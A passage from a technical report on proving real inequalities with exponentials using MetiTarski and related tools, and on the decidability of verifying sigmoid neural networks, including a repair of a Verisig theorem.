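- If c < 2, then e^c > (2 + c)/(2 − c), and refuting this requires an upper bound for e^c.

The function (2 + x)/(2 − x) is itself the first continued-fraction bound. The derivative of ln((2 + x)/(2 − x)) − x is x²/(4 − x²), so the proof used for degree 3 works here as well. With this bound as an axiom, the third case would end in one step. But the continued fractions in Paulson's list start at degree 2, so MetiTarski needs another upper bound u(x) that satisfies u(x) ≤ (2 + x)/(2 − x). Clearing the denominators gives a different polynomial condition for each candidate:

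| Upper bound for e^x | Remaining condition | Where it holds for 0 ≤ x < 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − x), for x < 1 | −x² ≥ 0 | only at 0 |
| 6/(6 − 6x + 3x² − x³), for x < 1.60 | x³(1 − x) ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Continued fraction of degree 3 | 20x³ ≥ 0 | everywhere |

The bound in the last row settles the third case. With the bound in the middle row, the decision procedure would rule out the violation only up to c = 1, and refuting the remaining clause, c > 1, would require another bound.

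All three bounds equal e^x at 0, but a bound must also be close enough to e^x near 0. There, (2 + x)/(2 − x) exceeds e^x by about x³/12, while 1/(1 − x) exceeds it by about x²/2, which is too much. The other two bounds differ from e^x by less than x³/12. Interval methods fail on this example, but MetiTarski can use a rational function that equals e^x at the point where the inequality becomes an equality.

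Akbarpour and Paulson's published results contain the third case in another form. One of their problems is

2t/(2 + t) ≤ ln(1 + t) for t ≥ 0,

and MetiTarski proved it in 0.110 seconds. Substituting t = 2x/(2 − x) turns 1 + t into (2 + x)/(2 − x) and the left side into x, which gives e^x ≤ (2 + x)/(2 − x) for 0 ≤ x < 2. The second lower bound for the logarithm in their list, (1 + 5z)(z − 1)/(2z(2 + z)) with z = 1 + t, is enough for a proof and leaves only t³ ≥ 0. The procedure by Achatz and colleagues proves the test inequality without any stock of bounds.

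### True inequalities beyond its reach

The University of Cambridge's *The MetiTarski Theorem Prover* explains that the tool is incomplete because the problem it addresses is undecidable. This applies to the full language, which includes sine. Tarski's question of whether the problem is decidable with the exponential alone remains open, but the method is incomplete there too, because a bound loses information wherever it differs from the function.

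The test inequality places the sigmoid below its tangent at 0. The tangent at ln 3, where the sigmoid has the value 3/4 and the slope 3/16, gives a similar inequality:

σ(x) ≤ 3/4 + (3/16)·(x − ln 3) for all x ≥ 0.

The inequality holds because the sigmoid is concave for positive x. To prove it, MetiTarski would have to replace ln 3 with a slightly larger rational number. At x = ln 3 the right side would then fall below 3/4, while every upper bound for the sigmoid is at least 3/4 there, so the proof would fail. More accurate bounds shrink this gap but never remove it. Substituting x = s + ln 3 would move the point of contact to s = 0, where the bounds for e^s are exact. Paulson notes that MetiTarski's mechanical process will not solve problems that need such changes of variable.

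The same difficulty arises when ln 3 does not appear in the formula. The inequality e^x + 9e^(−x) ≥ 6 has integer coefficients and becomes (e^x − 3)² ≥ 0 after multiplication by e^x. Equality holds only at x = ln 3, which is transcendental. A non-constant rational function with rational coefficients cannot equal 3 there, so any such lower bound for e^x must be less than 3. Replacing both exponentials with lower bounds therefore gives a sum below 6 at that point. The procedure for one exponentiated variable can prove the inequality because it works directly with the polynomial (y − 3)².

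Akbarpour and Paulson report that MetiTarski proves cos(πx) > 1 − 2x for 0 < x < 100/201 in 0.296 seconds but cannot prove it for 0 < x < 1/2. Both sides approach 0 as x approaches 1/2, and the fixed bounds for π are too imprecise near that point. MetiTarski also cannot prove an equation between non-algebraic functions. It would have to prove two inequalities whose sides are equal at every point, so replacing the functions with bounds must fail.

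When MetiTarski cannot prove a formula, it typically runs forever, whether the formula is true or false. So when a verification query checks a guarantee that does not hold, MetiTarski normally gives no answer and no counterexample.

Solvers based on interval arithmetic have different limitations. RSolver, for example, is guaranteed to terminate only on robust statements, those whose truth does not change when their constants change slightly. The inequality 1 + x ≤ e^x, which MetiTarski takes as an axiom, is not robust, because (1 + ε) + x ≤ e^x fails at x = 0 for every positive ε.

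### Problem sets and running times

In the 2010 evaluation, MetiTarski proved 79% of nearly 400 problems in under 40 seconds each on a 2.66 GHz Mac Pro. The problems came from textbooks, reference works and colleagues, and from control theory, hybrid systems and analogue circuits. A hybrid system combines continuous change with discrete switching, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off.

| Inequality | Range | Seconds |
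|---|---|---|
| e^(x − x²) ≤ 1 + x | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.125 |
| cos x ≤ (sin x)/x | 0 < x ≤ π | 0.143 |
| (1/2)·ln(x/y) > (x − y)/(x + y) | 0 < y < x | 0.181 |
| arctan x > 3x/(1 + 2√(1 + x²)) | x > 0 | 3.299 |
| arctan x > 8√3·x/(3√3 + √(75 + 80x²)) | x > 0 | 285.2 |

In the last example, the decision procedure accounted for 284 of the 285 seconds.

With a limit of 300 seconds, MetiTarski proved 314 problems. This is about 79% of nearly 400, so the extra time seems to have added few proofs. The proofs were short. Half had at most 50 steps, and the longest had 482.

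Success rates may be lower on new problems, because the developers collected these problems themselves and set the search weights by extensive testing. The user also had to select the axiom files. Paulson's 2012 project overview, *MetiTarski*, says that the program could by then select them automatically, but that a manual choice could still decide whether a proof succeeded.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, *MetiTarski* (2008), Akbarpour and Paulson used mostly Taylor bounds and proved 67% of their problems within 10 seconds each, compared with 76% in 2010. The two sets of problems differed, so the improvement does not measure the effect of continued fractions alone.

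### From two variables to nine

The number of variables is the main limit on what MetiTarski can prove, because the running time of cylindrical decomposition is doubly exponential in that number. The earliest version used a simpler decision procedure, which failed on polynomials of degree above about five or six. QEPCAD, which replaced that procedure, uses cylindrical decomposition. It easily handles the high degrees that accurate bounds produce, but it is slow with more variables. Paulson reports in *Overcoming Intractable Complexity in an Automatic Theorem Prover for Real-Valued Functions* that MetiTarski could seldom prove theorems in more than two variables with QEPCAD. It proved theorems with up to five variables using Mathematica's decision procedures, and up to nine using Z3.

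Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that combines a search over the "and", "or" and "not" structure of a formula with procedures for arithmetic. Its procedure for polynomials only decides whether a system of conditions has a solution. This is enough for MetiTarski, which uses Z3 only to check whether a literal can be true in its context.

The figures of five and nine come from the largest problems MetiTarski solved, and they don't show how often it succeeds on problems of that size. The 2012 overview describes one nine-variable problem, about two aircraft turning in two dimensions. The variables are the time, the four starting coordinates and the four components of velocity. The claim is that the square of the distance between the aircraft stays above 2 for 10 units of time. MetiTarski took 924 seconds to prove this, with only six spent on the resolution search.

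The claim holds by a wide margin. The starting positions are more than 19 units apart in the first coordinate, and this gap shrinks by less than 0.5 within the given ranges. The squared distance therefore stays above 340, well above the required 2. Even crude bounds for sine and cosine would suffice, so nearly all the time went into polynomial conditions with too many variables.

Paulson's 2013 lecture, *MetiTarski's Menagerie of Cooperating Systems*, describes two of the changes to Z3 that made such problems feasible. One switches off a step that factors polynomials in one variable, which the developers could predict would be unnecessary. The other is called model sharing. When Z3 finds values that satisfy a system of conditions, it passes them to MetiTarski. If the same values also satisfy a later system, MetiTarski can skip the call to Z3.

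None of the three procedures is best for every problem, and QEPCAD remained the fastest in many cases. Zongyan Huang, a student at Cambridge, therefore tried to use machine learning to predict the best one for each problem. Her support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes of examples, used features of the original problem, such as the number of variables and which special functions occur. In 2013 the work was still experimental, and Paulson gave no success rates.

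A similar choice is the order in which cylindrical decomposition eliminates the variables, since this order strongly affects the number of cells. Machine learning is attractive for both choices because a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot make a proof incorrect.

### Uses in engineering proofs

Paulson recommends MetiTarski for engineering inequalities, which often hold with some margin and for no elegant reason. A hybrid system with linear differential equations is a typical source. A computer algebra system solves the equations, and the safety condition becomes an inequality with exponentials, sines and cosines. One such condition, from a collision avoidance system, is

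12 − 14.2e^(−0.318x) + (3.25·cos(1.16x) − 0.155·sin(1.16x))·e^(−1.34x) > 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.

MetiTarski proved it in 25 seconds. It does not model the switches of a hybrid system, so another tool has to analyse those.

William Denman combined the two parts in a way that tolerates failed proofs. His program divides the states of a system into finitely many regions and uses MetiTarski to rule out impossible ones. The remaining regions form a finite model that a model checker can search exhaustively. If MetiTarski fails to exclude an impossible region, the model is larger than necessary but still covers everything the real system can do.

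The Cambridge page also lists a 2022 paper on fixed- and floating-point algorithms for transcendental functions and two papers on analogue circuits, one of which covers noise and manufacturing variation. Other proofs concern the stability of flight controllers. They use Nichols plots, which show how strongly a control system amplifies and delays signals of each frequency. These plots lead to inequalities with arctangents, logarithms and square roots.

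Two larger systems can call MetiTarski directly: KeYmaera, a prover for hybrid systems, and PVS, a proof assistant that NASA uses to verify aerospace software. Both accept its results without checking them. According to the 2014 lecture, MetiTarski is much faster than the automation already in PVS. William Denman and César Muñoz, who developed the PVS link, suggest using it while developing a proof and then switching to slower methods that PVS can check in full.

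### What an independent checker can confirm

MetiTarski writes its proofs in a standard format that other programs can read. A checker has to follow only the final proof, not the whole search, so most of its work is modest. Logical steps and arithmetic simplification are easy to repeat. The axioms were once a weak point because some had been checked only by visual inspection with a computer algebra system. *Real-Valued Special Functions* (Paulson, 2014) replaced that inspection with Isabelle proofs. The current edition also covers the arctangent bounds, except for one file that only two problems use.

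How to check the decision procedure's answers remains unsolved. When QEPCAD reports that a system has no solution, it supplies no evidence. Paulson compares this with asking whether a large number is prime. We can check a claimed factor with one division, but if the answer is only "prime", we have nothing to check. Confirming a cylindrical decomposition seems to require repeating the whole computation, and running a second decision procedure means trusting that program instead.

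A sum of squares would be better evidence. For example, x² − 6x + 12 = (x − 3)² + 3 shows that the polynomial is positive, and a checker only has to expand the right side. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Exp_Bounds* uses such certificates for several denominators in the exponential bounds. For others, such as the cubic N(x) above, it uses a verified version of Sturm's method.

Isabelle can therefore check some polynomial conditions in one variable, including simple ones like 20x³ ≥ 0 from the test inequality. In 2014, there was still no general, efficient method for several variables. Grant Passmore was then developing a decision procedure inside MetiTarski that would justify its answers, but it handled only one variable. In 2022, Paulson wrote that connecting MetiTarski to Isabelle would take an enormous amount of work for an unclear benefit. Another program can therefore check a MetiTarski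 proof except for the steps that rely on the decision procedure, and no existing tool can check all of those steps automatically.

### Maintenance and current alternatives

The latest version on the Cambridge page is 2.4, released on 21 October 2014. Paulson's main collection has held nearly 900 problems since 2012, and applications have generated thousands more. He reports that MetiTarski solves the vast majority in under a second but has not caught on as Isabelle has. He says that perhaps its most serious limitation is the small number of variables it can handle. The verified bounds are part of a library of Isabelle proofs, and the library's edition of them is more recent than the program, dating from February 2026. Anyone proving a sigmoid inequality in Isabelle can use them without MetiTarski.

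The proof assistant Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) offers a more automatic route. *Proving tight bounds on univariate expressions with elementary functions in Coq* (Martin-Dorel and Melquiond, 2016) combines interval arithmetic with series expansions, and Coq checks the resulting proof. This avoids MetiTarski's reliance on an unchecked decision procedure. The method is for expressions in one variable and, like other interval methods, naturally has difficulty at points where the two sides of an inequality touch.

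The SMT solver cvc5 is under active development and accepts exponentials and sines. It also uses bounds, but it creates them during the search. At first it treats e^x as an unknown number u. If it finds a candidate solution in which u differs from e^x, it adds a bound that excludes the candidate and searches again. Most of the bounds are straight lines. Tangents bound the exponential curve from below, and a chord between two points of the curve bounds it from above between those points. Straight lines keep the polynomial conditions simple, and the solver adds detail only where a candidate requires it.

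But straight lines alone cannot prove the test inequality. The chord from 0 to a positive number h has slope (e^h − 1)/h, which is greater than 1. The curve (2 + x)/(2 − x) has slope 1 at x = 0, so the chord lies above it just to the right of 0. A chord from a negative number to a positive one is already above the curve at 0. Some candidates near 0 therefore remain however many chords the solver adds, whereas MetiTarski's cubic continued fraction excludes them all at once.

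## Networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer applies a sigmoid to several weighted sums of the inputs, then takes a weighted sum of the results. Two neurons such as σ(y₁ + y₂) and σ(y₁ − y₂ + 1) already contain exponentials of two independent quantities, which the Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure does not accept directly. But if the query uses the inputs only inside the sigmoids and in linear constraints, a change of variables turns these exponentials into polynomials. *Verisig* contains a decidability theorem based on this idea. As stated, the theorem excludes almost every network with biases, but a small change to the proof removes this restriction.

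### Turning sigmoids into rational functions

Take the neuron σ(y₁/2 − y₂/3 + b), and let z₁ = e^(y₁/6) and z₂ = e^(y₂/6). Then e^(y₁/2 − y₂/3) equals z₁³/z₂², and the neuron's output is

e^b·z₁³/(z₂² + e^b·z₁³).

The exponential function is increasing, so the condition α ≤ y₁ ≤ β becomes e^(α/6) ≤ z₁ ≤ e^(β/6). Apart from the constants e^b, e^(α/6) and e^(β/6), only polynomials with integer coefficients remain.

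Theorem 3.3 in the 2018 version of *Verisig* applies this substitution to a network with any number of inputs and hidden neurons. The first-layer weights must be rational, and d is the product of their denominators. The query is whether every output the network can produce on a given box of inputs satisfies a given formula ψ of Tarski arithmetic. According to the theorem, if e^b is rational for every hidden-layer bias b, and e^(α/d) and e^(β/d) are rational for the ends α and β of every input interval, then the whole query is a formula of Tarski arithmetic and is therefore decidable.

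### A condition that excludes ordinary biases

By the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, e^b is transcendental for every nonzero rational b. The condition therefore allows b = 0 and irrational biases such as ln 2, but excludes every nonzero rational bias, such as 1 or 0.1.

The condition also restricts the inputs. The only rational number allowed as an interval end is 0, so a box with rational ends would have to be a single point. Even a network without biases fails the condition if its inputs range between 0 and 1. Tarski arithmetic can describe any algebraic number, so the theorem could allow algebraic values of e^b instead of only rational ones, but this would not admit any more rational biases.

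The version of *Verisig* published in 2019 keeps the condition and spells it out as b = ln r for a rational r. It also requires the network's parameters to be rational. Together, the two requirements force every hidden bias to be 0. A small network that the same paper uses as an illustration is

3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2), for 2 ≤ y₁ ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2.

Both of its biases and all four interval endpoints violate the condition. The later journal article, *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), repeats the theorem with the condition unchanged.

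### Would a slight change to the network help?

Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild in the 2018 and 2019 versions, because arbitrarily small changes to the weights can satisfy it. This is true under the 2018 wording, where a bias of 1, for example, can become ln 2.7183, a change of less than 0.00001. It is not true under the 2019 wording, where a bias of 1 would have to become 0. In the journal article, they instead suggest enlarging the input intervals slightly, which fixes the interval ends but not the biases.

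An answer about the altered network is also not automatically an answer about the original. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so moving a bias by δ changes the neuron's output by at most δ/4. A guarantee that holds with enough room to spare therefore carries over. But consider the guarantee

σ(y + 1) + σ(−y − 1) ≤ 1,

which holds with equality for every y. Rounding e and 1/e to four decimals replaces the biases 1 and −1 with ln 2.7183 and ln 0.3679. The new biases add up to slightly more than 0, and as a result the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1 for every y. The altered network violates the guarantee everywhere, while the original satisfies it everywhere.

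A guarantee that holds on the enlarged box also holds on the original, but a counterexample found on the enlarged box may lie in the added strip.

An exact theorem is less necessary if small errors are acceptable. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the reachability problem for networks is NP-complete when the answer may be off by a tolerance ε.

### Keeping the exponential constants

The constants do not have to be rational. It is enough that they are all powers of a single number, and for rational biases and interval ends they are. Let m be a common denominator of these numbers, and let t = e^(1/m). Then e^b = t^(mb), where mb is an integer. The repaired argument has four steps:

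1. Let d be a common denominator of the first-layer weights, and replace each input yⱼ with a positive variable zⱼ that stands for e^(yⱼ/d).
2. Replace the condition yⱼ ≤ β with zⱼ^d ≤ t^(mβ), and treat lower bounds in the same way.
3. Write every sigmoid as a quotient of polynomials in t and the zⱼ, and clear the denominators, which are always positive.
4. Add an outermost variable x with the condition mx = 1, and write e^x for t.

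The result has the form "there are x, z₁, …, zₚ such that mx = 1 and …", with x as the only variable in an exponential. The procedure of Achatz and colleagues decides sentences of this form without assuming any conjecture. The repair is a deduction from the published results and does not appear in any of the three versions of the theorem.

The procedure also needs fewer steps than usual. Eliminating z₁, …, zₚ leaves polynomial conditions on t alone, and since x is fixed at 1/m, there are no roots to isolate. The only remaining step is to find the signs of some integer polynomials at t = e^(1/m), which the zero test from the Hermite–Lindemann theorem makes possible.

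For the illustrative network above, d = m = 10 and t = e^(1/10). The output is

3t·z₁³z₂²/(1 + t·z₁³z₂²) + 5t²·z₁z₂⁵/(1 + t²·z₁z₂⁵), for t² ≤ z₁ ≤ t³ and t ≤ z₂ ≤ t².

Suppose the guarantee is that the output never exceeds 6.5. The output increases with both variables, so the worst case is z₁ = t³ and z₂ = t². Substituting these values and clearing denominators shows that a violation exists exactly when

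3t^29 − 3t^15 − 7t^14 − 13 > 0.

At t = e^(1/10) the left side is about −0.31, so the guarantee holds. The largest output is about 6.494.

### A running-time bound from stochastic games

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti use the same device to decide whether a measure of risk exceeds a threshold in stochastic games, where players choose actions and chance determines what happens next. The resulting formula contains powers of a constant, such as e^(−η), with several rational exponents. They take the least common multiple d of the exponents' denominators and add a variable whose d-th power is the constant. They then eliminate all the real variables while treating the constant as free, and determine the signs of the remaining polynomials at its actual value. Earlier proofs of decidability depended on Schanuel's conjecture when the base was e.

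For any fixed algebraic η, their algorithm takes at most exponential time. This bound includes the last step, because such constants have a known root barrier, and the number of digits it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the polynomial.

The argument should carry over to networks with one hidden layer. If we introduce a positive variable t with t^m = e, the constant is e whatever the denominators in the network. A query with a quantifier-free output condition could then be decided in time exponential in the query's length.

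### Which queries the repair covers

Decidability does not depend on the number of inputs or hidden neurons. Constraints on the inputs may be any linear inequalities with rational coefficients, combined with "and", "or" and "not". For example, y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/2 becomes z₁^d ≤ t^(m/2)·z₂^d if m is even. The box may be unbounded, because an input without limits gives a variable zⱼ > 0.

Conditions on the outputs can be any formulas of Tarski arithmetic with rational coefficients, and they can also involve the hidden neurons. A classifier that chooses the class with the largest output gives conditions such as u₁ > u₂. If the output layer applies another sigmoid, conditions can still compare two outputs, because the sigmoid is increasing, or compare an output with 1/2, because σ(u) > 1/2 means u > 0. But σ(u) > 3/5 means u > ln(3/2), which introduces a second transcendental constant that is not a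 power of t.

Queries about two inputs at once also fit. To check that raising y₁ never lowers the output, we can place two copies of the network side by side, which gives one hidden layer with twice as many neurons. The query is then whether there are two inputs that differ only in y₁, where the one with the smaller y₁ gives the larger output.

The hyperbolic tangent needs no new theory, because tanh x = 2σ(2x) − 1. If the inputs are restricted to a grid, such as the whole numbers, each zⱼ must be an integer power of a fixed number. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti have a separate algorithm for such conditions.

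The repair does not cover nonlinear conditions on the inputs, such as y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1, or comparisons between an input and an output, because the substitution turns yⱼ into d·ln zⱼ, which is not a polynomial in zⱼ.

The proof by Isac and colleagues that verification is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem concerns networks in general, so it does not conflict with the result for one hidden layer. *Verisig* defends the restriction to one hidden layer by arguing that such networks can approximate any function a deeper network might compute. However, replacing a trained deep network with a shallow one again changes the network, and a guarantee for the shallow network applies to the original only with a bound on the difference between their outputs.

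### A network with two inputs

Consider the network

h = σ(y₁ + y₂) − σ(y₁ − y₂ + 1)

on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. For which rational numbers c can the output be at least c?

All the weights and the bias are integers, so d = m = 1 and t = e. With z₁ = e^(y₁) and z₂ = e^(y₂), the first neuron is z₁z₂/(1 + z₁z₂) and the second is t·z₁/(z₂ + t·z₁). Over a common denominator, two terms t·z₁²z₂ cancel, and h ≥ c becomes

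z₁·z₂² − t·z₁ ≥ c(1 + z₁·z₂)(z₂ + t·z₁), where z₁ and z₂ lie between 1 and t.

A program would eliminate z₁ and z₂ by cylindrical decomposition, but here we can do it by hand. Increasing z₂ raises the first neuron's output and lowers the second's, so the best choice is z₂ = t. The output is then

(t − 1)/(1/z₁ + 1 + t + t·z₁).

For z₁ ≥ 1 and t ≥ 1, the denominator never decreases as z₁ grows, so the best choice is z₁ = 1. The result of the elimination is

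t ≥ 1 and 2c(t + 1) ≤ t − 1.

At t = e, this holds exactly when c ≤ (e − 1)/(2(e + 1)), which is about 0.231. The network reaches this bound at y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1. The condition is t ≥ 7/3 for c = 1/5, which e satisfies, and t ≥ 3 for c = 1/4, which e does not. Equality cannot hold for rational c, because e = (1 + 2c)/(1 − 2c) would then be rational. So for such c, h can be at least c exactly when it can be greater than c.

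The same network shows that enlarging an interval even slightly can break a guarantee. On the unit square, h < 0.2311 holds with a margin of about 0.00004. If we move the upper end of y₂ from 1 to ln 2.72, an increase of less than 0.001, the output can reach 0.2313. Moving it to ln 2.7183 would be safe, but the user cannot know in advance which change is small enough.

The repaired method also handles alternating quantifiers, because the exponentiated variable remains outermost. Suppose that y₁ is a disturbance and a controller may choose y₂ after seeing it. Can the controller always achieve h ≥ 3/20? The best choice is still z₂ = t, and the worst disturbance is now z₁ = t. For t ≥ 1, the elimination gives

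3t³ − 17t² + 23t + 3 ≤ 0.

At t = e the left side is about 0.16, so the answer is no. In the worst case, the controller achieves only about 0.1497. Equality is also impossible, this time because e is transcendental, so it cannot be a root of the cubic.

Since t stands for a fixed number, the threshold c can also remain unknown. The elimination then returns 2c(e + 1) ≤ e − 1, a polynomial condition on c in which e is a constant. Output-layer weights can remain unknown in the same way. For example, w·σ(y) ≤ 1 holds for all y between 0 and 1 exactly when w ≤ 1 + 1/e.

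### A single neuron with many inputs

If the network has only one neuron, polynomial conditions can involve its inputs and output together without restriction. As in the earlier query with one input, the neuron's argument x = w₁y₁ + … + wₚyₚ + b becomes the outermost variable, and the inputs y₁, …, yₚ remain ordinary variables.

For example, let u = σ(3y₁ + 4y₂), and ask whether some input satisfies

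y₁² + y₂² + u ≤ 1 and u > 9/10.

On the line 3y₁ + 4y₂ = x, the smallest value of y₁² + y₂² is x²/25. Eliminating the inputs and the output therefore leaves the question of whether some x satisfies

x²(1 + e^x) ≤ 25 and e^x > 9.

If e^x > 9, then x > 2, because e² is about 7.39. The left side of the first condition is then more than 4·10 = 40, so no input satisfies both conditions. Replacing 9/10 with 4/5 changes the second condition to e^x > 4, and x = 3/2 then satisfies both. In this case x varies over a range, so the procedure needs full root isolation, not only the signs at one point.

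The weights now appear as coefficients instead of exponents, so extra decimal places make the coefficients longer but do not raise the degrees. If the input constraints are linear and the only output condition is a rational threshold, Weispfenning's older linear procedure is enough, and the sample solution it returns would be a counterexample.

### How precise weights raise the cost

For a full hidden layer, each decimal place in the weights makes the polynomials larger. With inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron σ(1.37y₁ + 0.82y₂ − 0.45) becomes

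z₁^137·z₂^82/(t^45 + z₁^137·z₂^82), where t = e^(1/100) and z₁ and z₂ lie between 1 and t.

The theorem in *Verisig* takes d to be the product of the weights' denominators, but their least common multiple works just as well and can give much smaller exponents. For six weights with denominator 100, the product is 10^12, so the weight 1.37 turns into the exponent 1,370,000,000,000. With the least common multiple, which is 100, the exponent is 137.

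Davenport and England's bound on the number of cells in a cylindrical decomposition contains the factor (2D)^(2^n − 1), where D is the highest degree and n is the number of variables. For two inputs, n is 3, because t counts as a variable during the elimination. Going from integer weights to weights with two decimals can raise D by a factor of 100 and so multiply the bound by 100^7, or 10^14. Raising d from 100 to 10^12 would multiply it by a further 10^70. Each additional input raises n by one, which roughly squares the bound.

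Wider networks also require more computation. Clearing the denominators of 16 neurons, each with exponents up to 200, can produce a polynomial of degree 3,200 in each input variable, with tens of thousands of terms. Keeping the neurons' outputs as separate variables would avoid these long products, but it would raise n from 3 to 19 and the exponent 2^n − 1 from 7 to 524,287.

High powers can also be split up by repeated squaring. For example, z^137 equals z·z^8·z^128, and seven new variables for z², z⁴, …, z^128 reduce every condition to a low degree. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti use this kind of splitting to get their exponential bound. Their elimination algorithm can handle the extra variables, but cylindrical decomposition would be harder with them than with the high powers.

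There appear to be no published timings for the REDLOG implementation on neural networks.

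## Deeper networks, mixed constraints and the sizes reached in practice

In a second hidden layer, each sigmoid acts on the outputs of other sigmoids. Replacing the inputs by exponential variables still turns the first layer into rational functions, but the second layer then contains exponentials of those functions. *Verisig* gives this as the reason its one-layer proof does not extend to deeper networks, which it covers only under Schanuel's conjecture. However, some two-layer queries need only one exponential, and others reduce to the one-layer case. These cases follow from the procedures described earlier, but no published theorem seems to cover them.

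### Two layers that need only one exponential

Suppose a network has rational weights, any number of first-layer neurons without biases, and one second-layer neuron. Suppose also that the query constrains only the output and the signs of the inputs, for example by requiring y ≥ 0. If d is a common denominator of the first-layer weights, we can replace each input y with z = e^(y/d). The condition y ≥ 0 becomes z ≥ 1, and every first-layer output becomes a quotient of integer polynomials in the new variables.

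Let s be the argument of the second-layer neuron, a weighted sum of first-layer outputs plus a bias. A polynomial equation therefore connects s to the variables z, and the neuron's output is e^s/(1 + e^s). With s as the outermost variable, e^s is the only exponential in the sentence, and the Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure decides the sentence without relying on any conjecture. The second-layer bias can be any rational number, because it enters only as a term in s.

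For example, let

u = σ(4σ(y₁ − y₂) − 3σ(y₁ + y₂)), with y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0,

and ask whether u can exceed 3/4. Here d = 1 and

s = 4z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − 3z₁z₂/(1 + z₁z₂), with z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≥ 1.

Increasing z₂ lowers s, so for any z₁, s is largest at z₂ = 1, where s = z₁/(1 + z₁). This is always less than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. At the other extreme, s approaches −3 without reaching it. Eliminating z₁ and z₂ therefore leaves the question of whether e^s > 3 for some s between −3 and 1. No such s exists, because s < 1 gives e^s < e < 3.

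Conditions can also involve the first-layer outputs, since these are rational functions of the variables z. The function v(x) = σ(5σ(x) − 5/2) − σ(x), which earlier served as an example for exp-log root isolation, therefore belongs to this class. With q = σ(x) − 1/2, the equation v(x) = 0 becomes σ(5q) = 1/2 + q, or

(1 − 2q)·e^(5q) = 1 + 2q.

Substituting s = 5q and multiplying by 5 gives (5 − 2s)e^s − 2s − 5 = 0. Both coefficients have degree 1, so by the pseudo-derivative chain bound there are at most three real roots. The left side is positive at −2, negative at −1, positive at 1 and negative at 2, so there are exactly three roots, 0 and about ±1.776, as before. The exp-log method's general guarantee relies on Schanuel's conjecture, but the Hermite–Lindemann theorem is enough for this function.

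Biases in both layers cause no difficulty if the inputs are unrestricted and the first-layer weight vectors are linearly independent. The arguments of the first-layer neurons can then take any combination of real values, whatever the biases are, so their outputs h₁, …, h_k fill the open cube (0, 1)ᵏ. The rest of the network has one hidden layer and takes its inputs from this cube, so the repaired one-layer argument shows that queries about its outputs are decidable.

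For example, a network can have first-layer neurons h₁ = σ(3y₁ + y₂ + 2) and h₂ = σ(y₁ − y₂ − 1) and output σ(h₁ + h₂) − σ(h₁ − h₂ + 1). The output is the two-input network from the previous section, with its inputs h₁ and h₂ now ranging over the open unit square. It can be at least c exactly when c is less than (e − 1)/(2(e + 1)), about 0.231. This shortcut of treating the first-layer outputs as free inputs requires at least as many network inputs as first-layer neurons, and it fails when the query limits the network inputs to a box, as most verification queries do.

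### What a bias, a second neuron or a disc adds

In the network with one second-layer neuron, a first-layer bias of 1 multiplies one of the exponentials by e. An input limit such as y ≤ 1 has a similar effect. Elimination then leaves polynomial conditions on s, e^s and the constant e, and the coprimality argument behind root isolation no longer fully works.

If two coprime polynomials of this kind both vanish at s = a, then a and e^a both depend algebraically on e. This can happen when a is rational, because e^a is then a power of e, but an algorithm can test those points exactly. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem rules this out when a is algebraic and irrational. The remaining candidates are transcendental numbers such as a = e. Excluding a = e would require proving that e and e^e are algebraically independent, which nobody has done.

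The gap affects the guarantee more than everyday use. For x ≥ 0, the smallest output of the network σ(σ(x + 1)) is σ(σ(1)), about 0.67504. Computing this value to five digits is enough to show that the output cannot be as low as 0.675. A numerical comparison also settles any other rational threshold, unless σ(σ(1)) equals it exactly, which we can rule out only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

A second neuron in the second layer usually adds a second exponential. The neurons σ(s) and σ(2s) can both be written in terms of e^s, but σ(σ(x)) and σ(σ(2x)) involve e^(σ(x)) and e^(σ(2x)), and neither is a power of the other. With a single input x, a network of any depth is still an exp-log function, so root isolation decides queries about it if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

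Curved input regions cause trouble even in one hidden layer, unless it has only one neuron. Suppose the inputs lie in the disc y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1 and we want the maximum of σ(y₁) + σ(2y₂). The exponential substitution does not turn the disc into a polynomial condition. If we keep y₁ and y₂ instead, the maximum lies on the circle at a point where

y₂·σ′(y₁) = 2y₁·σ′(2y₂).

This equation contains two variables together with their exponentials.

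For networks with several inputs and any number of layers, the general fallback is Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) notes that this procedure needs Schanuel's conjecture only to guarantee that it terminates. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which encounters the same type of formula in planning under uncertainty, reports that no unconditional decidability result is known for real arithmetic with the exponential function.

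### Why general networks are as hard as Tarski's question

Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and NLReLU activations is decidable exactly when the full theory of the reals with exponentiation is. NLReLU, which is less common than the others, is defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Bollig presents the same theorem, also with NLReLU.

One approach is to translate a network into a formula neuron by neuron, as in the first examples with a single sigmoid. For an NLReLU neuron with input x and output y, the formula contains e^y = z + 1, where z = ReLU(x). A procedure for the full theory would decide every verification query.

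The other direction has to build exponentials and products out of neurons. A query only asks whether suitable numbers exist, so we can also use a neuron backwards. For x between 0 and 1, consider these conditions:

- x = σ(a), which makes a equal to ln x − ln(1 − x);
- x = tanh(b), which makes 2b equal to ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x);
- c = NLReLU(x), which makes c equal to ln(1 + x).

Then a − 2b + c is exactly ln x. At x = 1/2, for example, the sum is 0 − ln 3 + ln(3/2) = −ln 2. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. Inverting the logarithm gives the exponential function, and uv = e^(ln u + ln v) gives products of positive numbers. A few case distinctions handle zero and negative factors.

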